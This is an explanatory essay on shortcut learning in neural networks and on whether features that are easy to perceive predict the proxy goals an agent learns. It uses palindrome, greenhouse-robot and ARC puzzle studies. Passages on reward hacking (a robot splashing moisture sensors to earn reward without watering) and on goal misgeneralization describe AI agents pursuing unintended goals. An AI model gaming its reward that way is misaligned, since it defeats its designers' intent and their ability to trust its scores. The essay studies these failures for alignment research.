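# Which simple heuristics AI models use when the intended structure is hard to perceive, and whether this predicts proxy goals

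## Features, heuristics and proxy goals: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model learns a rule from data, and that rule is often not the one its designer intended. An image classifier may label cows correctly because it responds to the grass around them. The substitute rule often relies on something the model can detect with little computation, such as a count, a position, or a word that two sentences share. Similarly, some AI systems that learn by trial and error for a reward come to pursue an outcome that merely accompanied reward during training, and they keep pursuing it when it no longer accompanies reward. If these substitutes follow a regular pattern, a designer might be able to anticipate such unwanted goals before training begins.

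### How a network learns a rule

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The input arrives as numbers (the pixels of an image, or codes for pieces of text), passes through layers of simple processing units and comes out as an answer. In supervised learning, the simplest kind of training, a program gives the network an example, compares the network's answer with the correct one (the label), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this for many examples.

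Nobody specifies which properties of the input the network should use. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains, the layers come to respond to patterns that emerge in training: edges and basic shapes in the first layers of an image model, faces and objects in deeper ones. A *feature*, in the sense that matters here, is any property of the input that a model can detect and base its output on. The *target feature* is the one that defines the correct answer, and the *intended structure* is the property or rule that the designer wants the model to use. How easily a model can detect a feature depends partly on the input *representation*, the form in which the task reaches the model. A chess position, for example, can arrive as a photograph or as a list of 64 codes. (The word also covers the form in which a model holds a task internally.)

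Training scores a network only on the examples in the training set, and many rules can earn the same score. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note that two settings of a network's weights may both do well on the training data and still give different answers on later data. Training may produce either one, depending on chance (for instance, the random initial weights) and on *inductive biases*, the built-in tendency of a network and its training method to favour some rules over others.

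### A worked example: palindromes

Suppose a designer wants a network to recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The training set holds 1,000 strings. Half are palindromes, which all happen to have ten letters or more, like "detartrated". The other half are ordinary words of nine letters or fewer, like "garden".

The target feature is mirror symmetry. Checking it in an eleven-letter string takes five comparisons (first letter against last, second against second-to-last, and so on), and all five pairs must match. But answering "palindrome" whenever a string has more than nine letters also classifies all 1,000 strings correctly. Length is a *shortcut feature* here, meaning a feature that agrees with the target feature on most or all of the training data but not in general. The rule that relies on it is a *heuristic*. Testing on held-out strings from the same collection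 would not expose the heuristic, because the length rule gets those right too.

Besides length, another shortcut is to compare only the first and last letters. If 20 of the 500 ordinary words begin and end with the same letter, as "tablet" does, this rule gets 980 out of 1,000 right.

| String | Palindrome? | Length rule | First-and-last-letter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| detartrated | yes | right | right |
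| garden | no | right | right |
| tablet | no | right | wrong |
| level | yes | wrong | right |
| watermelons | no | wrong | right |

"Level" is a *distinguishing case* for length because the symmetry rule and the length rule give different answers for it. "Watermelons" is another. Neither exposes the first-and-last-letter rule, which gets both words right but fails on "tablet". A designer therefore needs some idea of which shortcut to suspect before building a test to expose it or repairing the training set. If the designer swaps 50 of the long palindromes for short ones, the length rule's accuracy drops to 95% and the symmetry rule's stays at 100%, but the first-and-last-letter rule is just as accurate as before.

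*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which feature a network will use. *Predictivity* is how often a feature alone gives the right label in training. It is 100% for symmetry and for length, and 98% for matching end letters. *Availability* is how easily the network can pick the feature out of its input. Symmetry and length are equally predictive, so predictivity cannot determine which of them a network will use, and in some of the paper's experiments networks favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. Availability depends on how the input is represented. If the designer pads every string with blanks to twenty characters, a single blank in the tenth position shows that the string is short. If the designer prints each string above its own reversal, the network can detect symmetry by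 checking whether the two rows match.

### Shortcut learning and attribute substitution

The term *shortcut learning* goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data drawn in the same way as the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. Their own toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules fit: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the object's location. A small network learned location, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing once location no longer went with the category. The authors remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over an image, could not have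 taken this shortcut. So the data alone do not settle which substitute appears. (Later papers often write "core" for the target feature and "spurious" for a shortcut feature.)

Animals do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtly different colours, although rats have only crude colour vision. The rats had been smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for odour.

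Kahneman and Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), described a related idea in psychology called *attribute substitution*, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), Kahneman gives the example of someone who is asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year, and answers according to how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. He also describes a direct test in which graduate students in psychology read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how probable it was that Tom had chosen each. Another group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student there. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.97, even though the experimenters had written the sketch to fit the fields with fewer students.

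The role of representation is the part of this that carries over best to networks. Kahneman shows a tower of blocks whose height is obvious, while the total area of the blocks has to be worked out. When the same blocks are laid flat, their area is obvious, but the height of the tower they would make is not. Both pictures contain the same information and differ only in its accessibility, Kahneman's word for how easily something comes to mind.

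The rest of the analogy is weaker. Kahneman's respondents understood the question but failed to notice that they were answering a different one, and people who do notice adjust their answer or drop it. The palindrome network was given only strings and labels, not the question. Length accounts for those labels as well as symmetry does, so the network makes no errors by using length until it meets a string for which the two give different answers. A language model that receives its task in words is closer to the human case, since it may be able to apply the stated rule and still rely on something easier. People also register the same kinds of properties automatically, such as size, distance and similarity, whereas what is easy for a network varies with its design and earlier training. Kahneman did not expect a general theory of accessibility soon, but thought the lack did little harm as long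 as researchers could test claims about accessibility independently. One such test for networks counts the bits that a small trained probe needs to encode a feature.

### Learning from reward

Supervised learning provides the right answer for every training example, while *reinforcement learning* provides only a score. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts in an *environment* and receives a numerical *reward*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in the systems discussed here a neural network computes it. A *training episode* is one complete attempt at the task. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led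 to high reward become more probable. Developers also train language models this way, with rewards from human ratings or from automatic checks of mathematics and code.

A hypothetical robot has to water dry plants in a simulated greenhouse. It gains a point for watering a plant in dry soil and loses a point for watering one in wet soil, which is what the designer wants. Dry and wet soil look much alike through the robot's camera. But in every training episode the dry plants are in clay pots and the wet ones in plastic pots, so the robot learns to seek out clay pots and water them. Watering clay pots is a *proxy goal*, meaning an outcome that an agent competently pursues because it went with reward in training, though it is not the intended outcome. As long as the dry plants are in clay pots and the wet ones in plastic, the designer can't detect the proxy goal from the robot's score.

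Now the owner moves the robot to a second greenhouse, where the wet plants are the ones in clay. The robot steers around the benches, refills its can and pours without spilling, but it waters the plants that are already wet and drowns them. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal. A robot that got stuck against the first bench would also have failed, but through incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider the competent failure potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

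*Reward hacking* is a different problem, because there the fault lies in the reward. Suppose the designer cannot check the soil and awards a point whenever a moisture sensor in a pot switches from dry to wet. A robot that learns to splash the sensors and leave the roots dry gains reward without doing the task. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a badly specified reward still scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it, so the two failures can be distinguished by score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can occur in one system. The sensor-splashing robot, for example, might keep splashing sensors in a greenhouse where they are no longer connected to anything.

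*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking formally. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the designer's imperfect stand-in. R̃ is *unhackable* if raising the expected total of R̃ can never lower the expected total of R. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose among actions at random), this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Hacking is therefore almost always possible, though the theorem does not identify which hack a given agent will find. The paper calls R̃ a "proxy reward". This is a signal the designer provides, whereas a proxy goal is something an agent pursues.

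### The argument from shortcuts to proxy goals

Shah and colleagues concede that the idea of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal an agent will learn. It only establishes that more than one is possible. They suggest that a better understanding of inductive biases could make prediction feasible, and Langosco and colleagues likewise leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Shortcut learning is an obvious place to look for an answer, and the hope of finding one there rests on an argument with four premises:

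1. When the target feature is hard to perceive, a model uses an easier feature that agrees with it in training.
2. It is possible to know before training which easier feature this will be.
3. Reinforcement learning selects features in the same way as supervised learning.
4. When an agent relies on a feature, this amounts to pursuing a goal, or leads to it.

If all four hold, a designer can anticipate proxy goals. In the greenhouse example, the designer would notice that the camera barely registers moisture, list the visible things that go with dry soil, and identify the pots as the easiest to detect. The designer would then put some dry plants in plastic pots before the first episode.

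If "easier" only means "whatever the network turned out to use", the first premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. It needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the outcome. Anatomy provided one for the rats, because it gave an independent reason to think that colour would be hard for them.

Someone who accepts the first premise may still doubt the second. In the palindrome task, a designer could list length and matching end letters as candidates without knowing which one a model would learn. Published rules of thumb can also lead to different predictions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take as their key heuristic that, all else equal, policies are more likely to learn the goals that correlate more consistently with reward. This heuristic favours predictivity, though they also expect training to favour simple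 goals. Langosco and colleagues put more weight on ease of learning. If drooping leaves went with dry soil in 97% of cases and clay pots did in 90%, but the pots were far easier to see, the two approaches could predict different proxies.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways that might matter for the third premise. First, the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets, so a robot that stops approaching plastic pots will not find out that some of them hold dry plants. Second, a proxy can be *denser* than the intended objective, meaning that it provides something to aim at more often than the reward arrives. This has no counterpart in a list of labelled strings. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour denser proxies.

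The fourth premise has the least in common with the study of classifiers, since a network that sorts strings by length is not pursuing length. Even an agent may use a feature without pursuing it, as when a robot uses the door to work out where it is but has no tendency to go there. The size of the step from using a feature to pursuing it depends on what counts as a goal. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour in a given setting amounts to performing some task well, with no need for desire or an inner representation of a goal. By that standard, the clay-pot robot has a goal if it waters clay pots competently in the second greenhouse. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also uses a broad definition, under which even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" is a motivation. Ngo and colleagues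 are concerned with something stronger, a policy that consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A robot that merely pours by reflex whenever clay fills the camera's view would not meet that standard, and it would also be less troublesome because it would not go looking for clay pots behind a closed door.

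## What makes a structure hard to perceive, and how to measure it

To test the first premise of the argument from shortcuts to proxy goals, researchers have to measure how hard the target feature is to perceive without looking at which feature the model uses. They also have to distinguish between three kinds of difficulty, because the target feature may be missing from the input, present but hard to extract, or extracted by a model that still bases its answer on something else.

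### Missing, costly or unused

Suppose a program cuts every string in the palindrome task to its first four letters. "Detartrated" becomes "deta", and no network, however large, can tell from those letters whether the full string was symmetric. Whatever the network learns instead will be a shortcut. More training won't fix this, so the designer has to change the input.

Some structure is hard to perceive because a still image doesn't show it. This happens in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games for testing AI agents, in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. Each frame is a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells, and in many of the games one of the shapes on the grid is the player's own piece. A still frame can't settle which shape that is, but one key press can, because the player's piece moves in response. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*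 (Banwait, 2026) describes a program that guesses from the look of a frame, for instance by favouring compact, multicoloured shapes. It picked the right shape in only 6 of 14 keyboard games that weren't used to develop it.

Whether information is missing can also depend on the agent's memory. Banwait advises against sending an agent only the cells that changed since the previous frame. The first frame and these lists of changes together determine the whole board, but an agent that no longer has the earlier frames cannot recover the cells that stayed the same.

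The letters of a word are an example of information that is available to a language model but takes an extra step to use. A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are chunks of characters and often whole words, and the model receives one code number for each. The number for "straw" doesn't show that the word contains an "r". A model can still learn how tokens are spelled, because its training text contains plenty of indirect evidence, but it has to recall the spelling before it can use the letters.

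*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect on practical tasks that need little reasoning beyond handling the characters correctly. In one task, the model receives a log of keystrokes, including backspaces, and has to give the final text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which answer straight away, got none of these right, while GPT-5 got all of them right and DeepSeek-R1 got 94%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they used those steps to split tokens into letters. On the keystroke tasks, GPT-5 produced about 46 times as many tokens as GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1 about 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Reducing the reasoning effort of another model, o4-mini, from high to low lowered its accuracy from 47% to 20% at restoring text in which look-alike characters replaced letters. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 got only 40%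 of cipher answers exactly right, though most of the rest were close.

The same difficulty affects agents that receive a map as text, with one character for each wall, box or player. A tokenizer may merge several squares into one token, which makes it hard for the model to tell which column an object is in.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a way to make spelling easier for models to perceive, by adding spelling information to the numerical vector that represents each token. This improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling. But tokens are unlikely to fully explain why models struggle with letters, since Hou and colleagues note that models without a fixed tokenizer struggle with them too.

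Some models appear to extract the letters and then fail to use them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on how often a given letter occurs in a word, and required them to answer immediately. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly everything, which is about as simple as a heuristic can be. Yet a simple classifier could predict the letter count from the models' early and middle layers.

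To find out where the count got lost, Datta and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and saved its internal states. Then they ran it on an altered prompt, with "ada" in place of "apple", and copied the saved state of one component at a time into this second run. Let Δ be the model's preference for the original prompt's correct answer over the main alternatives. The effect of a component is then

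(Δ patched − Δ altered) / (Δ original − Δ altered),

which is 1 if the copied state fully restores the preference, 0 if it does nothing and negative if it pushes the correct answer down. A few components in the last layers had negative effects. The test used only prompts on which the model already leaned towards the right answer, so it is indirect evidence about the failures. The authors therefore also converted the state at each layer into the answer that it would produce if the network stopped there, and again found that late layers suppressed the correct count.

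The models in this experiment had at most 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading systems, but something similar occurs in larger models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that leading models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown the same steps in isolation. In such cases a clearer input may not help much, and the remedy would have to come from training or from a prompt that makes the model check its work.

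### Probes and description length

The classifier that read letter counts from the middle of a network is a *probe*. To build one for symmetry, a researcher feeds strings to a trained model without changing its weights and records the numbers one layer produces for each string. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the string is a palindrome. If the classifier works on new strings, the layer must contain information about symmetry.

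A probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a model represents, because the probe can learn the task by itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, demonstrated this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes on two tasks. One was to predict the part of speech of each word in a text. The other was a *control task* devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb throughout. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them. On ELMo's lowest layer, probes reached 93.7% accuracy for the real parts of speech and 96.3% for the random tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents the random tags better than it represents grammar.

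Voita and Titov solve this by measuring how much effort the probe needs as well as how well it performs. In their setup, Alice has the model's internal representations of some examples along with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, but 6.6 bits when the probe is confidently wrong and p is 0.01. A good probe therefore makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and the message has to account for that too.

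The *prequential* code, also called the online code, handles this by sending the labels in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block without any help from a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

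If the first block has t₁ labels, the total, called the *description length*, is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label),

where each p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks only. A feature is more *extractable* from a model the smaller this total is.

In this example, each of 800 strings has two yes-or-no labels, "longer than nine letters" and "palindrome". The designer has to choose strings in which the two properties vary independently, because otherwise a probe for palindromes could rely on length. The blocks end at the 100th, 200th, 400th and 800th strings. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels in that block.

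| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Length: probability | Length: bits | Symmetry: probability | Symmetry: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 strings | 0.90 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 200 strings | 0.97 | 9 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 400 strings | 0.99 | 6 | 0.90 | 61 |
| Total | | | 130 | | 350 |

In the third row, −log₂ 0.70 is 0.515, so 200 labels at 0.515 bits each take 103 bits. Without a probe, all 800 labels would take 800 bits. Suppose both probes classify 99% of new strings correctly after training on all 800 strings. The symmetry labels still take 350 bits to encode, compared with 130 for the length labels, because the symmetry probe predicted labels poorly until it had seen several hundred examples.

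In the ELMo experiment, description length was shorter for the real parts of speech than for the random tags, as it should be. On the lowest layer, the real parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302. On the next layer up, they took 96 and 515, a fivefold difference, while the accuracies were only 5.6 percentage points apart (97.5% and 91.9%). Voita and Titov got similar results with a second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. When they changed the probe's size and depth, description length stayed stable but accuracy did not.

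Description length is still only partial evidence about the three kinds of difficulty. The bits a probe saves cannot, on average, exceed the information the representation carries about the label, so a clear saving shows that the information is present. A long code is ambiguous, because the information might be missing or might be too hard for a small probe to extract. Even when the code is short, the model may not use the feature, as the suppressed letter counts illustrate.

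The measurement also applies only to a particular model, and even a particular layer, so a designer can't look up how extractable symmetry is in general. It matters to the argument about proxy goals mainly because experimenters can measure extractability before training on a task and then predict which feature the network will rely on, as some have done.

### Changing the encoding and keeping the task

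Probing requires access to a model's internal states, which most leading developers don't give to outsiders. Outsiders can instead use a behavioural test, in which they present the same task in two encodings and compare the model's accuracy. If a program can convert each encoding into the other without loss, both contain the same information, so any difference in accuracy must come from how hard that information is to extract or use.

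Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) suit this test well. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A model can receive the grids as images or as lists of digits. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats separately for finding the rule and for applying it. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini saw the example pairs as images instead of text, the rules they stated led to 3 to 3.5 percentage points more correct answers. When the models had to apply a given rule, images made them much less accurate. The accuracy of o4-mini fell from 45.5% with text to 25% with images, because models confuse a cell with its neighbours in a picture.

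Neither encoding is easier overall. An image keeps vertically adjacent cells next to each other, while a list of digits can separate them by dozens of tokens but gives the exact value of every cell. Zhang and colleagues observed that models working from text relied more on statistics such as how often each value occurs, the kind of substitute the first premise predicts.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) tried to measure how much of the difficulty of such puzzles is perceptual, using models that take both images and text. In the ordinary condition, a model received all the images of a puzzle and gave an answer. In the two-stage condition, a model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so that it could not compare them and start looking for the rule. A model then received the images again, together with the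 descriptions, and tried to solve the puzzle.

They ran this on three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings, works out which concept the first group shares and the second lacks, and sorts new drawings by that concept. ACRE shows collections of objects and whether a board lights up with each one, then asks what the board will do with other collections.

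| Puzzles | Solver | Images only | With the solver's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, GPT-4o also wrote descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, to use in solving the problems. Accuracy rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved on its own. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had reliable descriptions of the pictures.

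Wang and colleagues then read samples of the models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. About 80% began with a perception error, such as a misread shape. This figure can overstate the role of perception, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A failure counted as perceptual even if the model would still have missed the rule after reading the grid correctly. Their counts suggest that this was common. Among 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the total only fell from 44 to 37. Reasoning errors replaced about half of the perception errors that the descriptions removed. The ACRE results support their thesis better. With GPT-4o's descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 made 9 errors on 50 puzzles instead of 32, and none of the 9 was perceptual.

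A more basic objection is that describing an image changes its content as well as its encoding. A description leaves some things out and adds others, and the experimenters' prompts told the models to attend to what people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves the reasoning as hard as before, since each description draws on only one image. But much of the difficulty of an ARC puzzle is in deciding which cells to treat as a unit. The phrase "a red square in the corner" already groups four cells into one object and ignores every other way to group them. If the rule is about squares, part of the puzzle has been solved before the solver starts. A control in which the model described each grid cell by cell would help to separate the effect of human priors from the effect of putting the content into words.

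Perception and reasoning may not be cleanly separable. GPT-5 perceives the letters in a token by reasoning about them, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which encoding worked better depended on the step. But the first premise only requires a way to make the target feature easier or harder to access while the task stays the same. Switching between digits and images does that, without anyone having to decide which part of the model's work counts as perception.

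The encoding also affects how hard a puzzle is for people. Wang and colleagues point out that an ARC puzzle is far harder for a person when printed as nested lists of numbers than when shown in colour, though they didn't test this. The same effect occurs with Kahneman's blocks. Comparing people who see pictures with models that get digits therefore exaggerates the difference in reasoning ability. But people and models can find different encodings hard. A list of 400 digits is tiring for a person but gives a model exact values, which is why o4-mini applied rules better from text. A designer who judges by eye how hard a structure will be for a model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the difficulty.

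### From integers to images in a maze game

Banwait's November 2026 study found the largest effect of encoding. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 maze game, which takes a person about 10 actions. The game and prompt template were the same each time.

| What the model received | Actions | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| The frame as 4,096 integers | 200–300 | no |
| An image of the frame | 12–24 | yes |
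| The image and a breakdown of its structure | 12 | yes |
| The image, the breakdown and the ability to run code | 6 | yes |

Working from integers, the model kept running into walls until it ran out of actions. We would expect this if adjacency is present in the integers but hard to extract, since the cell below each cell comes 64 numbers later.

However, Banwait ran each condition only once, so another run might have come out quite differently, and the table doesn't show how often the model would fail on integers. (Oddly, two of the conditions have a range of actions, although a single run has a single count.) Only the step from integers to image changes the encoding alone, since the other steps add analysis or tools. Even in that step, the thousands of integers per frame take up much more of the model's context window than an image does. In a further comparison on a harder level, the model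 used up its actions when it had only screenshots, but needed 6 when it also had a briefing on what every object was and how the game worked. That briefing contained most of what a player is supposed to discover.

The larger runs in Banwait's study give less support to its conclusion that perception, not planning, determines success on ARC-AGI-3. Banwait built an agent around an open model that acts by writing code, and added a program that computes facts about each frame (which objects the player can reach, which shapes match when rotated) and passes them to the agent as text with an annotated map. Across the 25 public games, the agent scored 59.4% without this program and 63.5% with it. A four-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance. The difference may be so small because an agent that can write code can extract the structure for itself.

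Other results fit that explanation. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the developers of a toolkit for building agents, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games using text grids and no screenshots. The agent could search a log of earlier frames and run programs on them, and it wrote 734 scripts. The same model had scored 30.16% on the official test, although the conditions and the games may have differed. The design came from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which proposes that an agent should record every observation and action in a log and search it with code. GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own programs for reading the board when it was tested in the PRO-LONG setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A few lines of code can easily recover the adjacency that took Gemini 3.1 Pro so much effort to recover from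 raw integers.

The leading models now solve these games almost completely. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people, and when the benchmark appeared in March 2026 the leading models all scored below 1%. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed these scores, among others:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
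| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |

The highest scores depend partly on the test setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a *provider adapter*, which lets a model use its developer's own system for managing long conversations. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model was allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Memory problems therefore explain much of what might have looked like an inability to perceive the games.

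A designer's list of hard-to-perceive structures therefore goes out of date quickly, and it has to specify the tools and memory the model will have. An agent that can run code may check a property directly, while a smaller model without code, trained on the same task, would use a shortcut.

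## Grid puzzles written as numbers: what models use in place of objects

Language models usually receive ARC puzzles as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. To find an object, such as a square or a line, a model has to work out which digits belong together. Finding the largest or most frequent digit is easier. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined how often models solve the puzzles using such properties. They first posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised and retitled it.

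The models in this study inferred each rule from two to four demonstrations in the prompt, without any change to their weights. A shortcut feature only had to fit those demonstrations, and coincidental fits are common with so few.

### The ConceptARC experiment

The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a 2023 collection that is simpler than ARC and covers 16 concepts, such as "above and below", "inside and outside" and "count". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, which makes 480 puzzles. Beger and colleagues gave them to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw the grids either as images or as digits that stood for colours, from 0 (black) to 9 (brown). In some runs they could write and run Python code. Each model had to return the finished grid and state the rule behind it in plain English.

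The researchers then compared every stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. A *correct-intended* rule fits the demonstrations and captures the intended idea. A *correct-unintended* rule fits the demonstrations through some other property. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. One person sorted each rule, a second checked the result, and the team discussed doubtful cases. To test how reliable the sorting was, four people independently sorted 192 rules. On average, any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with a Cohen's κ of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For comparison, the team had answers and stated rules from people who had solved the same puzzles as coloured pictures in the 2023 study.

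With text input and no Python, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% people had scored. The table gives results with Python, the setting in which the team classified the rules of all three models.

| Model | Right grids, text | Right text grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
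| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. On images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Many of these failures involved misread grid sizes or misplaced objects. Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rule from text and understated how well they found it from images.

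### What stood in for objects

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code. The codes are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could change Gemini's order without changing how the coloured grid looks. In another puzzle, the answer is the middle colour, and a model found it from how often each value occurs.

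Colour codes also misled o3 in a puzzle about "above and below", in which one colour stands out by its position. The model identified this colour as the one with the largest code, which happened to be true in both demonstrations. Beger and colleagues found this kind of rule especially often in puzzles where the solver has to select or overwrite colours according to where they are. Their other examples include these:

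| What the puzzle is about | What the model used | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something is inside a shape | Whether it touches empty cells that connect to the edge of the grid | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Separating objects from noise | The majority colour among each cell's four neighbours | o3 |
| Which shape is at the bottom of a stack | Which colour has the lowest density | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Completing a shape to match a grey template | Deleting the most frequent colour | o3 |

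Density here means the number of cells of a colour divided by the area of its *bounding box*, the smallest rectangle that contains them all. The rule often works because a shape that lies under another one loses visible cells while its bounding box stays the same. For instance, a red 5-by-5 square under a solid blue 3-by-3 square has 16 visible cells in a box of 25, a density of 0.64, while the blue square has a density of 1. In the puzzle that Claude solved this way, the rule gives the right answer for the other test grids too, so ConceptARC could not expose it. A distinguishing case is easy to invent, however. In this grid, a blue L (code 1) lies on top of a red square (code 2):

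```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 2 2 2 0
0 2 2 2 2 2 0
0 2 2 1 2 2 0
0 2 2 1 2 2 0
0 2 2 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

20 of the 25 cells in the square's box are visible, a density of 0.80. The L fills 5 of the 9 cells in its box, a density of 0.56, so the density rule wrongly puts it at the bottom.

Gemini's connectivity rule is harder to classify. It turns a magenta cell black if the cell touches black cells that connect to the edge of the grid, which is close to what "outside" means. But it works on one cell at a time, so it would erase a thin magenta line outside the shape but not the centre of a 3-by-3 magenta block. So some of the rules counted as unintended may be reasonable ways to compute the intended concept that fail only on unusual grids.

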